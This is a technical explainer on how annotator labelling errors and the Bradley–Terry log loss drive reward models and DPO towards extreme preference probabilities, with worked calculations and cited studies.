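# Label Noise and Extreme Probabilities in Preference Models

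## What does a preference model predict, and what counts as a labelling error?

A preference model predicts the probability that a person comparing two outputs will prefer one to the other. Developers of AI chatbots train such models on large collections of recorded choices and use the predictions to improve the chatbot, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the recorded choices are mistakes, made when an annotator misreads an answer, loses concentration or clicks the wrong button. Researchers call this label noise, though they also use the term for several other things. The mistakes matter because standard training can drive a preference model towards probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, but the choices of people who occasionally make mistakes are not that predictable.

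### From one choice to a probability

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. For each comparison, an annotator reads a conversation and two answers to its last message, each from a different language model. The annotator chooses one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, or rejects both answers. There is no grade for "equally good". Three to five people judge each pair independently. The developers average the three judgements that are closest together, but drop the pair if even those three differ widely. The simplest kind of training uses only the direction of the result, so each record consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer.

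The annotator can be a person or a language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes preference training on answers that another language model had scored. The definitions below apply to both kinds of annotator.

Most preference models are reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score. The margin, m, is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. To get from a margin to a probability, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that has the same form as the rating formula in chess:

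P(annotator prefers the first answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, or σ(m) for short.

| Margin m | Odds on the first answer | Probability of preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 6.9 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Each additional 2.3 points of margin multiplies the odds by about ten. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore takes about as much extra margin as going from 90 to 99 percent, even though the probability hardly changes.

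Bradley and Terry had in mind items that are compared many times, like teams in a league. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had each played more than 26,000 matches on average, with preference datasets, where an answer typically appears in a single comparison. One comparison is not enough to estimate an answer's score directly, so a neural network computes the score from the text, and what it learns from one pair carries over to others.

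### How hard one label pushes

Training adjusts the network to lower the log loss, which is minus the (natural) logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Put the labelled winner first, so that a positive margin agrees with the label. The loss on one comparison is then

L(m) = −log σ(m)

If the model gave the recorded label 90 percent, the loss is 0.11. If it gave the label 10 percent, the loss is 2.3.

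The slope of this loss tells us how strongly the comparison pulls on the margin. The logistic function has the derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

dL/dm = −σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m))

Training raises the margin m with a strength of 1 − σ(m), which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. This is the comparison's gradient weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.001 at 6.9, so labels that the model already predicts well barely change it. At a margin of −2.2 the weight is 0.9, so a contradicted label, meaning one that the model predicts to be wrong, has close to the maximum weight. The weight depends only on the margin and not on whether the label is correct, so a careless click and a considered judgement with the same margin get the same weight.

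### Two ways to use the model

In the older pipeline, developers first train a reward model and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. High scores alone are a risky target, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the language model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the version from which the training started. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The training maximises

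average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. The ideal language model gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the score, and Z(x) is the constant that makes each prompt's probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the ideal model's odds between them are the reference model's odds times e^(m/β). The size of the margin m therefore matters in this pipeline, as well as its sign. When β is 1, a margin of 2.2 multiplies the odds by 9 and a margin of 6.9 multiplies them by about 1,000. A smaller β makes both factors larger.

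Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, does without the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the score, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In the difference between two scores the Z(x) term cancels again, leaving a margin that anyone can compute from the two language models:

m = β [ log(π(winner|x)/π_ref(winner|x)) − log(π(loser|x)/π_ref(loser|x)) ]

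DPO puts this margin into the same log loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The gradient weight is the one derived above, with an extra factor of β. A large margin means the language model itself has changed relative to the reference model. If β is 0.1, predicting the recorded winner with 90 percent probability requires the language model's log-odds for the winner over the other answer to be 22 higher than the reference model's.

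### Four things that go by the name of noise

The Bradley–Terry model already includes some randomness in annotators' choices. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each answer has a fixed true value, and an annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values, then picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those in the table. When the scores are close, each answer is chosen about half the time, while at a margin of 10 the lower-scoring answer is chosen only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The model predicts that annotators will sometimes pick the slightly weaker of two similar answers, so such a choice is not an error that needs correcting.

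Slips do not fade in this way, because a person may click the wrong button however obvious the choice is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips. They allowed for random answers in their preference model, reasoning that a rater's chance of error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Raters who answer at random, out of boredom or to finish quickly, can also err even when the choice is obvious.

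*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of preference learning on simulated robots, includes several artificial teachers. One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry rule. Another always identifies the better behaviour but reports the opposite 10 percent of the time. Two learning algorithms that did fairly well with correct labels often did poorly with either teacher, so even the randomness inside the Bradley–Terry model can hurt learning. Ordinary log loss describes that randomness correctly, and more data will average it out, but the loss has no term for the second teacher's errors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper with the same two teachers, describes the second as producing labels "that no reward function can explain".

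It is debatable how much real label noise is constant across pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests both uniform flips and flips that fall mostly on close pairs, and presents the latter as more realistic. If errors occurred only on close pairs, the Bradley–Terry model would need little repair. But even a small share of careless answers on easy pairs would break it, because it assigns almost no probability to errors there.

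An annotator who finds two answers equally good but has no option to mark a tie must pick one arbitrarily. The Bradley–Terry model can give each answer a 50 percent chance of winning, but it has no outcome for a tie, and the pick is recorded in the training data as an ordinary win. Many developers discard such pairs. Wang and colleagues exclude any pair whose average grade rounds to zero from reward-model training. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept near-ties in ordinary DPO training for translation and summarisation. The resulting models stayed closer to the reference model and mostly did worse at the task. Results were better with two older extensions of Bradley–Terry that give ties their own probability. An arbitrary pick between equally good answers carries little information, but it is hard to call it an error,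 because there was no correct label.

Finally, people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. It attributed most of this disagreement to vague prompts or differences in taste, such as whether someone likes detailed or short answers, and less of it to annotator error. Yet Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these datasets favoured one response about as strongly on the contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

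Consistent disagreement between annotators can look exactly like slips. Suppose one annotator in ten dislikes long answers on principle, and a batch of pairs compares long answers with short ones. However strongly the other nine prefer the long answers, about 10 percent of the labels will favour the short ones. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, we cannot tell from the counts whether this happened or whether all the annotators agree and click the wrong button 10 percent of the time. Deciding how to handle these labels therefore partly means deciding whose preferences count.

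Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a more basic difficulty. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that people often answer questions on which they have no view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Someone who picks the same answer in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which is worth training on, or no preference at all, and a model of random choice does not distinguish the two. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The problem seems most troubling for value-laden questions. They accept that stable preferences probably exist for pairs with a clear difference in quality, which are also the pairs where a constant error rate most changes what a model should predict.

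### The flip rate and the random-response rate

In this report, a labelling error is a recorded choice that is the reverse of the one the annotator would have made if nothing had gone wrong. Sincerely preferring the weaker answer is not a labelling error. The flip rate, ε, is the probability of a labelling error. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes the standard assumption that every label has the same probability of being reversed, between zero and one half.

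Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded label before any slip. The label can then come about in two ways. Either the annotator preferred the recorded winner and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator preferred the other answer and a flip reversed it, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

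Other work uses the random-response rate, λ, which is the probability that the annotator ignores the answers and picks one by chance. The recorded label then has probability (1 − λ)p + λ/2, because a random pick lands on either answer half the time. This is the same formula as for reversals, with λ = 2ε. Half of all random picks are right by chance, so it takes twice as many of them as reversals to have the same effect. Psychologists who measure perception also count random responses, which they call lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5 percent lapse rate, which caps the share of correct responses at 97.5 percent. Anyone comparing published error rates needs to check whether each one counts reversals or random responses.

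The formula keeps the probability of a recorded label between ε and 1 − ε, however large the margin grows. With a flip rate of 5 percent, a pair at 50 percent stays at 50 percent because the flips in each direction cancel out on average. A pair at 90 percent drops to 86 percent, and one at 99.9 percent drops to just under 95 percent, which raises the expected number of contrary labels per 1,000 from 1 to about 51.

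## Why do the predicted probabilities run towards 0 or 100 percent?

With a flip rate of 5 percent, no recorded label has a probability above 95 percent, but the log loss doesn't keep predictions within that limit. If a model can agree with every label in its training data, larger margins always lower the loss, so the best fit has infinite margins and predicted probabilities of 0 or 100 percent.

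### One pair of answers

For a single pair with a single label, the slope of the log loss with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), which is negative at every finite margin. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.105 at a margin of 2.2 to 0.010 at 4.6 and 0.001 at 6.9. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimizes it.

A contrary label changes this. Suppose n annotators judge the pair and k of them choose the first answer. The total loss is

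−k log σ(m) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(m))

and setting its slope to zero gives σ(m) = k/n, or m = log(k/(n − k)). Four votes out of five give a margin of 1.4 and a probability of 80 percent. Five out of five give an infinite margin. The log loss simply reproduces the observed share of votes, which is sensible when there are many votes and extreme when there are few.

Researchers call a dataset separable if some set of scores agrees with every label. Doubling those scores doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every comparison, so training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent.

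### Ford's condition

When items take part in several comparisons, the results can also contradict each other indirectly, through a chain of other items. In 1957 Lester Ford worked out exactly when the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain his condition in terms of sports teams. For every way of splitting the teams into two groups, some team in each group must have beaten a team in the other.

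The fit breaks down if the teams can be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other. Adding one point to the score of every team in the winning group keeps the margins within each group the same but raises the margins between the groups, so the loss falls. We can repeat this forever, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

Three teams are enough to show the possible outcomes:

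- A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The results form a clean ranking, and every fitted probability goes to 100 percent.
- A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Each team has one win and one loss, so the best fit gives all three the same score and every game a probability of 50 percent.
- A and B each beat the other once, and both beat C. The fit gives 50 percent for A against B, but 100 percent for either of them against C.

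Comparing every pair of items therefore doesn't guarantee a finite fit. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that we can check Ford's condition only after the results are in. Repeating each comparison helps, because one side becomes less likely to win every time. If one side wins each comparison with probability p, it wins all L comparisons with probability p^L, and the other side wins them all with probability (1 − p)^L. When p is 80 percent, the chance that either side wins every comparison is 52 percent after three comparisons, 11 percent after ten and 0.1 percent after thirty. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this reasoning to show that a finite estimate becomes almost certain as the number of comparisons per pair grows.

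### Why preference data is usually separable

In preference datasets, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, with one label, so the losing answer has no wins and Ford's condition fails for every pair. The observed preference rate is therefore 0 or 1, whatever the true rate is.

Collecting a few more labels does not reliably solve the problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that 80 percent of people prefer. Three labels will all favour that answer about 51 percent of the time (0.8³), and the data then looks the same as if everyone preferred it. Combining several judgements into a single winner discards even the disagreement that annotators did express, because a narrow majority and a unanimous vote produce the same record.

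A reward model does not have a free score for each answer, however. It computes all its scores with the same network. In the usual design, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer turns its final internal state into a score. If h is that internal state (a list of numbers, or features) and w the layer's weights, the score is w·h and the margin is

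m = w·(h_winner − h_loser)

Training the layer is therefore ordinary logistic regression on differences between features. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, consider the case where there are at least as many independent features as data points. Linear algebra then guarantees that, for any set of labels, some weights give every comparison a margin of exactly 1, so the model can fit wrong labels as perfectly as right ones.

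The final layer typically has a few thousand weights, and many datasets have tens of thousands of comparisons, so the layer usually could not do this with fixed features. But developers generally train the rest of the network too. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models can have billions of parameters, far more than there are comparisons. Such a model can probably fit nearly every label on a pair that appears only once. Whether it does depends on how long and how hard developers train it.

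### How fast the margins grow

Margins do not jump to infinity. Suppose gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the loss, acts directly on the margin of one pair. The margin rises at a rate of 1 − σ(m), which is close to e^(−m) once m is large. Starting from zero, it follows

m + e^m = t + 1

where t is the step size times the number of steps. The model reaches 90 percent at t = 10, 99 percent at about 103 and 99.9 percent at about 1,005. Each additional nine takes ten times as much training.

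Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this for linear models. On separable data, every margin goes to infinity, the weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. The direction of the weights converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin for weights of a given size. Late in training, the model's ranking of answers may therefore hardly change while its probabilities keep moving towards 0 or 100 percent.

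The slow growth depends on the training method. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction settles much faster if the steps grow to compensate for the shrinking gradients. Adam, a popular method for training language models, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so I would not rely on the log t rule to keep margins small in practice.

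The problem shows up in the log loss on new comparisons but not in accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin. If a share q of new labels contradict the model, each at a margin of −m, those labels add at least q·m to the average loss. That amount grows without limit as m increases, even if the model's choices stay the same.

### What holds the margins back

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. Wu and colleagues analysed data with uncertain labels but so many features that the training set was still separable. They proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training instead runs to convergence, the log loss on new data goes to infinity, and the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a fixed positive value. A simulation with 1,000 data points and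 2,000 features showed the same pattern. The ideal stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown, so developers have to choose one by watching the loss on held-out comparisons.

A weight penalty works in a similar way. It adds (c/2) times the squared size of the weights to the loss, so that very large scores cost more than they save. In the one-pair case, with the margin itself as the only weight, the best margin satisfies

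1 − σ(m) = c·m

With c = 0.1, the solution is a margin of 1.6, or a predicted probability of 84 percent. With c = 0.01, it is 3.4, or 97 percent. Both margins are finite, but they differ only because the developer chose a different c. We cannot determine from a single label whether the true rate is 84 or 97 percent. Wu and colleagues also showed that stopping at time t resembles using a penalty with c = 1/t. The weights from the two methods differ in size by a factor of at most about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

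Shared features bring in information from other labels. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between ten pairs, and nine of the ten labels favour the more detailed answer. It minimises its training loss by giving all ten a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90 percent probability that the more detailed answer is preferred. This is how a model that sees only one label per pair can learn a moderate probability. The probability stays moderate until the network finds a feature that distinguishes the pair with the opposite label, which becomes more likely with repeated passes over the same data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) is one attempt to limit the damage from repeated passes by making rarely seen comparisons change the scores very little.

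### Why the KL penalty does not help

Developers might hope that the KL penalty would make extreme scores harmless. Azar and colleagues showed that it does not. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose annotators always prefer answer y to answer y′. The Bradley–Terry probability σ(m) equals 1 only if the margin between them is infinite.
2. The ideal language model's odds on the losing answer are the reference model's odds times e^(−m/β).
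3. As m goes to infinity, that factor goes to zero for every finite β. The losing answer ends up with probability zero, however strong the penalty and however likely the answer was under the reference model.

By contrast, a true preference of 80 percent gives a margin of 1.4. With β = 1, the ideal model multiplies the reference odds on the better answer by 4. With β = 10, it multiplies them by only 1.15. So a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference when the margin is finite. But if the pair has only a few labels and they all agree, the observed preference is 100 percent and the fitted margin is infinite, even though the true preference is 80 percent.

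Azar and colleagues also tested this on a toy problem with three possible outputs and one label for each pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. They trained a small model with DPO for 18,000 steps, ten times at each setting. At every value of β they tried, the model put all its probability on the top-ranked output. They expect a related failure to be more common in real data, where many answers appear only once and lose. DPO pushes the probability of such answers towards zero on almost no evidence. Their alternative loss, IPO, trains the model towards a finite margin instead.

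The older pipeline, which trains a separate reward model, has often worked well. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being underfitted. Its ideal scores would be infinite too, but developers regularise it and stop training long before that. The language model therefore receives finite scores, which the KL penalty can balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

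I find this convincing as an account of what tends to happen, but it does not show that DPO must do worse. The two methods have the same ideal solution when they start from the same finite scores, and developers can stop DPO early as well. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, agree that with one label per prompt the exact DPO solution ignores the reference model, however strong the penalty is. They attribute the reference model's remaining influence in practice to early stopping, weight penalties and the limits of the network.

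In the one-pair calculation, let u be the change in the language model's log-odds relative to the reference model, so that m = βu. If gradient descent acts directly on u, the margin m after training time t satisfies m + e^m = β²t + 1. At t = 10,000, u is about 46 when β is 0.1 and about 9 when β is 1. The stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference at that point, but u grows without limit in both cases.

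The effect of β therefore depends on when training stops. This also weakens the original case for DPO, which rests on an exact equivalence with the reward-based problem. In a small simulation, Hu and colleagues added the same weight penalty to both methods. The two methods' solutions matched when the penalty was zero and differed more as it grew. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when the data covers few of the possible answers.

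### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO need not move probability from the losing answer to the winning one. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that each answer has its own free parameter. A language model then approaches the lowest possible DPO loss whenever every losing answer's probability goes to zero and every winning answer keeps some probability above zero. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including to text that no annotator saw. A winning answer's probability could fall from 2 percent to 0.001 percent while the loss still approached its minimum.

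Fisch and colleagues also give a reason why training might find such solutions. They consider a very simple language model that chooses each word independently, and a winner and loser of the same length. DPO raises the probability of words that are more frequent in the winner than in the loser. The model can increase the margin most efficiently by favouring the single most distinctive word, so probability shifts towards texts that just repeat that word. The winner becomes less likely, and this happens faster when the two answers are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect the similar pairs therefore leaves the model underfitted on the others. Real language models are far more complicated, but they cite several reports of winning answers becoming less likely during DPO training.

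Label noise and infinite margins are only part of the explanation. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the winner 2 percent and the loser 1 percent, β is 1, and we train towards a target of 10/11 (about 91 percent) instead of 100 percent. The winner must then be 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 40 and 2 percent satisfy this, but so do 0.1 and 0.005 percent. A finite target removes the infinite margin but doesn't ensure that the winner stays likely, so Asadi and colleagues add a further constraint to the loss.

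### A reward model with a finite optimum

Some methods rule out infinite margins by design. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that takes example comparisons in its prompt and adapts its preferences to them. For each answer it produces a score and a measure of confidence. The score difference gives a mean preference probability μ = σ(m), and the two confidence values determine a number s that says how tightly the model's belief is concentrated around that mean. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability z. The training loss is

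−E[log z] + γ · KL(Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s) ‖ uniform)

The first term rewards confidence in the recorded winner. The second charges the model for moving away from a uniform prior, under which every preference probability is equally plausible, and γ sets the price. As μ approaches 1, the penalty pushes back with a force proportional to 1/(1 − μ), so the optimum cannot lie at the boundary. Hong and colleagues proved that it lies at

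μ = (1 + 1/γ)/(2 + 1/γ)

With γ = 1, the optimum is 2/3, a margin of 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the same probability after one win, starting from a uniform prior. With γ = 0.1, the optimum is 92 percent. The developers lower γ as the number of examples in the prompt grows, which lets the model become more confident. If γ is 1 with one example, it falls to 1/16 with sixteen, and the optimum rises to 94 percent.

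The proof treats each pair separately, as if the network could produce any output for it. The optimum is then the same for every pair, whether the choice is obvious or close, and any difference between pairs must come from shared features. So the method guarantees a finite margin, but the limit depends on the prior and the choice of γ, not on an estimate of how often annotators make mistakes.

### When an extreme prediction is correct

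A prediction near 100 percent can be correct. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the margin with the lowest average log loss over the whole population of comparisons is the true log-odds of the preference. This margin is 1.4 for a preference of 80 percent and infinite only if annotators would always make the same choice. With enough data, the log loss leads to the right probabilities, so the unjustified extremes come from having too few labels for such a flexible model.

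Some comparisons really are close to certain. A program that checks the answer to a sum, or runs code against tests, gives the same result every time. That result may be wrong, for instance if the tests miss a bug, but it is still predictable. A reward model trained on such results should predict them with near certainty, at least on questions it can solve itself.

Human labelers sometimes slip, even on clear questions. Practically everyone prefers an answer that says 2 + 2 = 4 to one that says 5, so the preference before any slip is close to 100 percent. If slips flip 5 percent of the labels, a prediction of 99.9 percent is about right for the preference but much too high for the label. The ordinary log loss uses a single predicted probability for both the preference and the label.

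## Why does a small error rate matter so much?

When a model uses one probability for both the preference and the label, a few annotator mistakes can change the scores a lot, even if annotators make mistakes only one time in twenty. Log loss is highest when a confident prediction turns out wrong, as happens when an annotator mislabels an obvious choice. These mistakes can also change the scores of answers whose own labels are correct.

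### The ceiling on recorded labels

With a flip rate of ε, a preference probability p becomes a recorded probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)p, a formula that *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) also applies to comparisons of material structures. However large the true gap between the answers, no one can justifiably predict a recorded label with more than 1 − ε confidence. Written as a margin, the ceiling is

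log((1 − ε)/ε)

The log-odds of the highest possible preference probability are 4.6 for a flip rate of 1 percent, 2.9 for 5 percent and 2.2 for 10 percent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. On average, half of those random answers are wrong, so the flip rate is 5 percent and the highest possible probability is 95 percent.

The ceiling affects margins well below it too. With a flip rate of 5 percent:

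| True margin | Preference before slips | Recorded preference | Margin implied by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

A margin of 1 loses about a tenth of its size, and a margin of 6 loses half. Margins above 6 are hard to tell apart in the records. The recorded rates for margins of 6 and 10 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so separating them by two standard errors would take about 80,000 labels on each pair.

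### What overconfidence costs

Suppose one answer is so clearly better that everyone prefers it, but slips reverse 5 percent of the labels. A model that gives this pair a margin of m has an expected log loss of

log(1 + e^(−m)) + εm

The first term shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while the second keeps rising. The expected loss is 0.199 for a prediction of 95 percent and 0.346 for a prediction of 99.9 percent, about the same as for 75 percent. At a margin of 14 the expected loss is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50 percent for every pair, even though the model ranks every pair correctly.

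Raising a prediction from 95 to 99.9 percent lowers the loss by 0.05 on each correct label but raises it by 3.9 on each flipped one. It takes 78 correct labels to offset one flip, so the more confident prediction lowers the average loss only if the flip rate is below about 1.3 percent.

### How many correct labels one flip cancels

The gradient weights give the same result from the side of training. At a margin of m, a correct label pulls the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(m), and a flipped label pulls it down with a strength of σ(m). The ratio between the two is

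σ(m)/(1 − σ(m)) = e^m

At a margin of m, one flipped label therefore balances e^m correct ones, which is 1 at a margin of zero, 20 at 3, about 400 at 6 and 22,000 at 10. If a model cannot tell a group of pairs apart, one flip in roughly 400 labels stops their shared margin at 6. Setting e^m equal to (1 − ε)/ε, the number of correct labels per flip, gives the same ceiling as before.

At a true margin of 6, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about one contrary label in 404. A flip rate of 5 percent raises that to about 21 in 404, and the model can fit the other 20 only by lowering the margin. On a pair with a true margin of zero, the best-fitting margin stays at zero, so a constant error rate distorts the margin most on the pairs that annotators find easiest.

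### Three outputs that no scores can fit

Label flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so the margin of A over B and the margin of B over C no longer sum to the margin of A over C. The flips would matter less if they shrank every margin by the same factor, because the model could then use smaller scores throughout.

Suppose answer A contains no factual errors, B contains one and C contains two, and each error costs 3 points. The true scores are then 6, 3 and 0. With a flip rate of 5 percent and as many labels as anyone could want, the results are:

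| Comparison | True margin | Recorded preference | Margin implied by the records | Best Bradley–Terry margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| B over C | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| A over C | 6 | 94.8% | 2.90 | 3.89 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The records imply a margin of A over C of 2.28 + 2.28 = 4.56 when the comparisons with B are added, but 2.90 when A and C are compared directly, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general rule that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and around this loop they sum to 1.66.

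Training settles on a compromise. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. With a step of d between neighbours, this means

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.907 + 0.948

and d is 1.95. The model now predicts 87.5 percent for the neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 98 percent for A over C, which is too high. Measured against the true scores, every margin is about a third too small. Yet the average log loss is only 0.01 above the lowest possible value, so a developer who watched the loss would probably not notice.

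If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a constant flip rate cannot change the order of the outputs, because the fit then ranks them by total wins and the better output always has more. If they compare some pairs more often than others, the order can change. Suppose W is 6 points better than Z, and X is 5 points better than Z. Annotators compare W directly with Z, but they compare X only with Y, which is 2.5 points worse than X and 2.5 points better than Z. They also compare Y with Z. The flips reduce the margin between W and Z from 6 to 2.90 and each 2.5-point margin to 2.01. The fit therefore places X 4.02 points above Z and ranks it above W, although W is better. Checking the fit would not reveal this error, because the comparisons form no closed loop and the Bradley–Terry model reproduces every recorded rate exactly.

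Less decisive annotators do not cause this problem. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define two kinds of noise. One reverses each label with a fixed probability ε. The other divides the true margin by a number ω before drawing the label, which makes annotators less decisive when ω is above 1. If ω is 2, the margins 3, 3 and 6 become 1.5, 1.5 and 3. These still add up, so scores half the original size fit them perfectly.

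Xing looked for closed loops that do not sum to zero in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2 percent of the pattern in the log-odds, measured by squared size. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produced 2.5 percent on average and rarely as much as 4.2. The misfit is therefore probably real, but it is small, about a tenth of that in the three-answer example. It does not show that voters err at a constant rate. Xing attributes it to some differences being harder to notice than others, but adds that pooling votes across people and prompts could have the same effect.

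### Compression and memorisation

The effect of a flipped label on a trained model depends on whether the model can distinguish that pair from the others. Suppose one answer is plainly better in each of 1,000 pairs, but 50 of the labels were reversed by mistake. A model that cannot tell which 50 pairs are mislabeled gives all 1,000 the same margin. Its loss is lowest when that margin is 2.94, which caps the probability it gives the better answer at 95 percent. It still ranks every pair correctly but understates how obvious the better answer is.

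A more flexible model can learn the 50 exceptions one by one, which makes the data separable. Its training loss then approaches zero while it becomes confidently wrong on those 50 pairs.

A second set of labels for the same pairs would show the difference between the compressed model and one that memorised the first set. With a flip rate of 5 percent, the new label disagrees with the old one on 9.5 percent of pairs, because an error may have occurred in either round. The compressed model has an expected loss of 0.199 on the new labels, which is the lowest possible. A model that memorised the first set with 99.9 percent confidence has an expected loss of 0.66, barely better than tossing a coin, even though its training loss was 0.001.

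Experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly show compression. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models for a single pass over about 160,000 public comparisons, with 0 to 50 percent of the labels flipped at random. On held-out pairs with their original labels, the average margin fell steadily as flips increased. It halved at 16 percent flips for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33 percent for one with 2 billion. A model that matched the recorded rates exactly would halve its smallest margins at 25 percent flips and a margin of 3 at about 15 percent. The smaller model's result is compatible with that, but the larger model's margins shrank more slowly. With half the labels flipped, confident correct predictions fell from 39 percent of the test pairs to almost none, but confident wrong predictions did not increase. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found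 that predicted probabilities moved toward 50 percent as flips increased.

Most of the effect of label errors does not show up in accuracy. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* accuracy held up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. Im and Li give a theoretical reason. They prove that if preferences are well separated in the model's internal features and there is enough data, a model trained for a limited number of steps still orders almost all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching 50 percent. Their error measure counts only margins with the wrong sign, so it misses margins that shrink without changing sign.

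Wu's results do not rule out memorisation, because Wu trained the model for one pass over the data and tested it on pairs it had not seen. Memorised labels would show up on the training pairs. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

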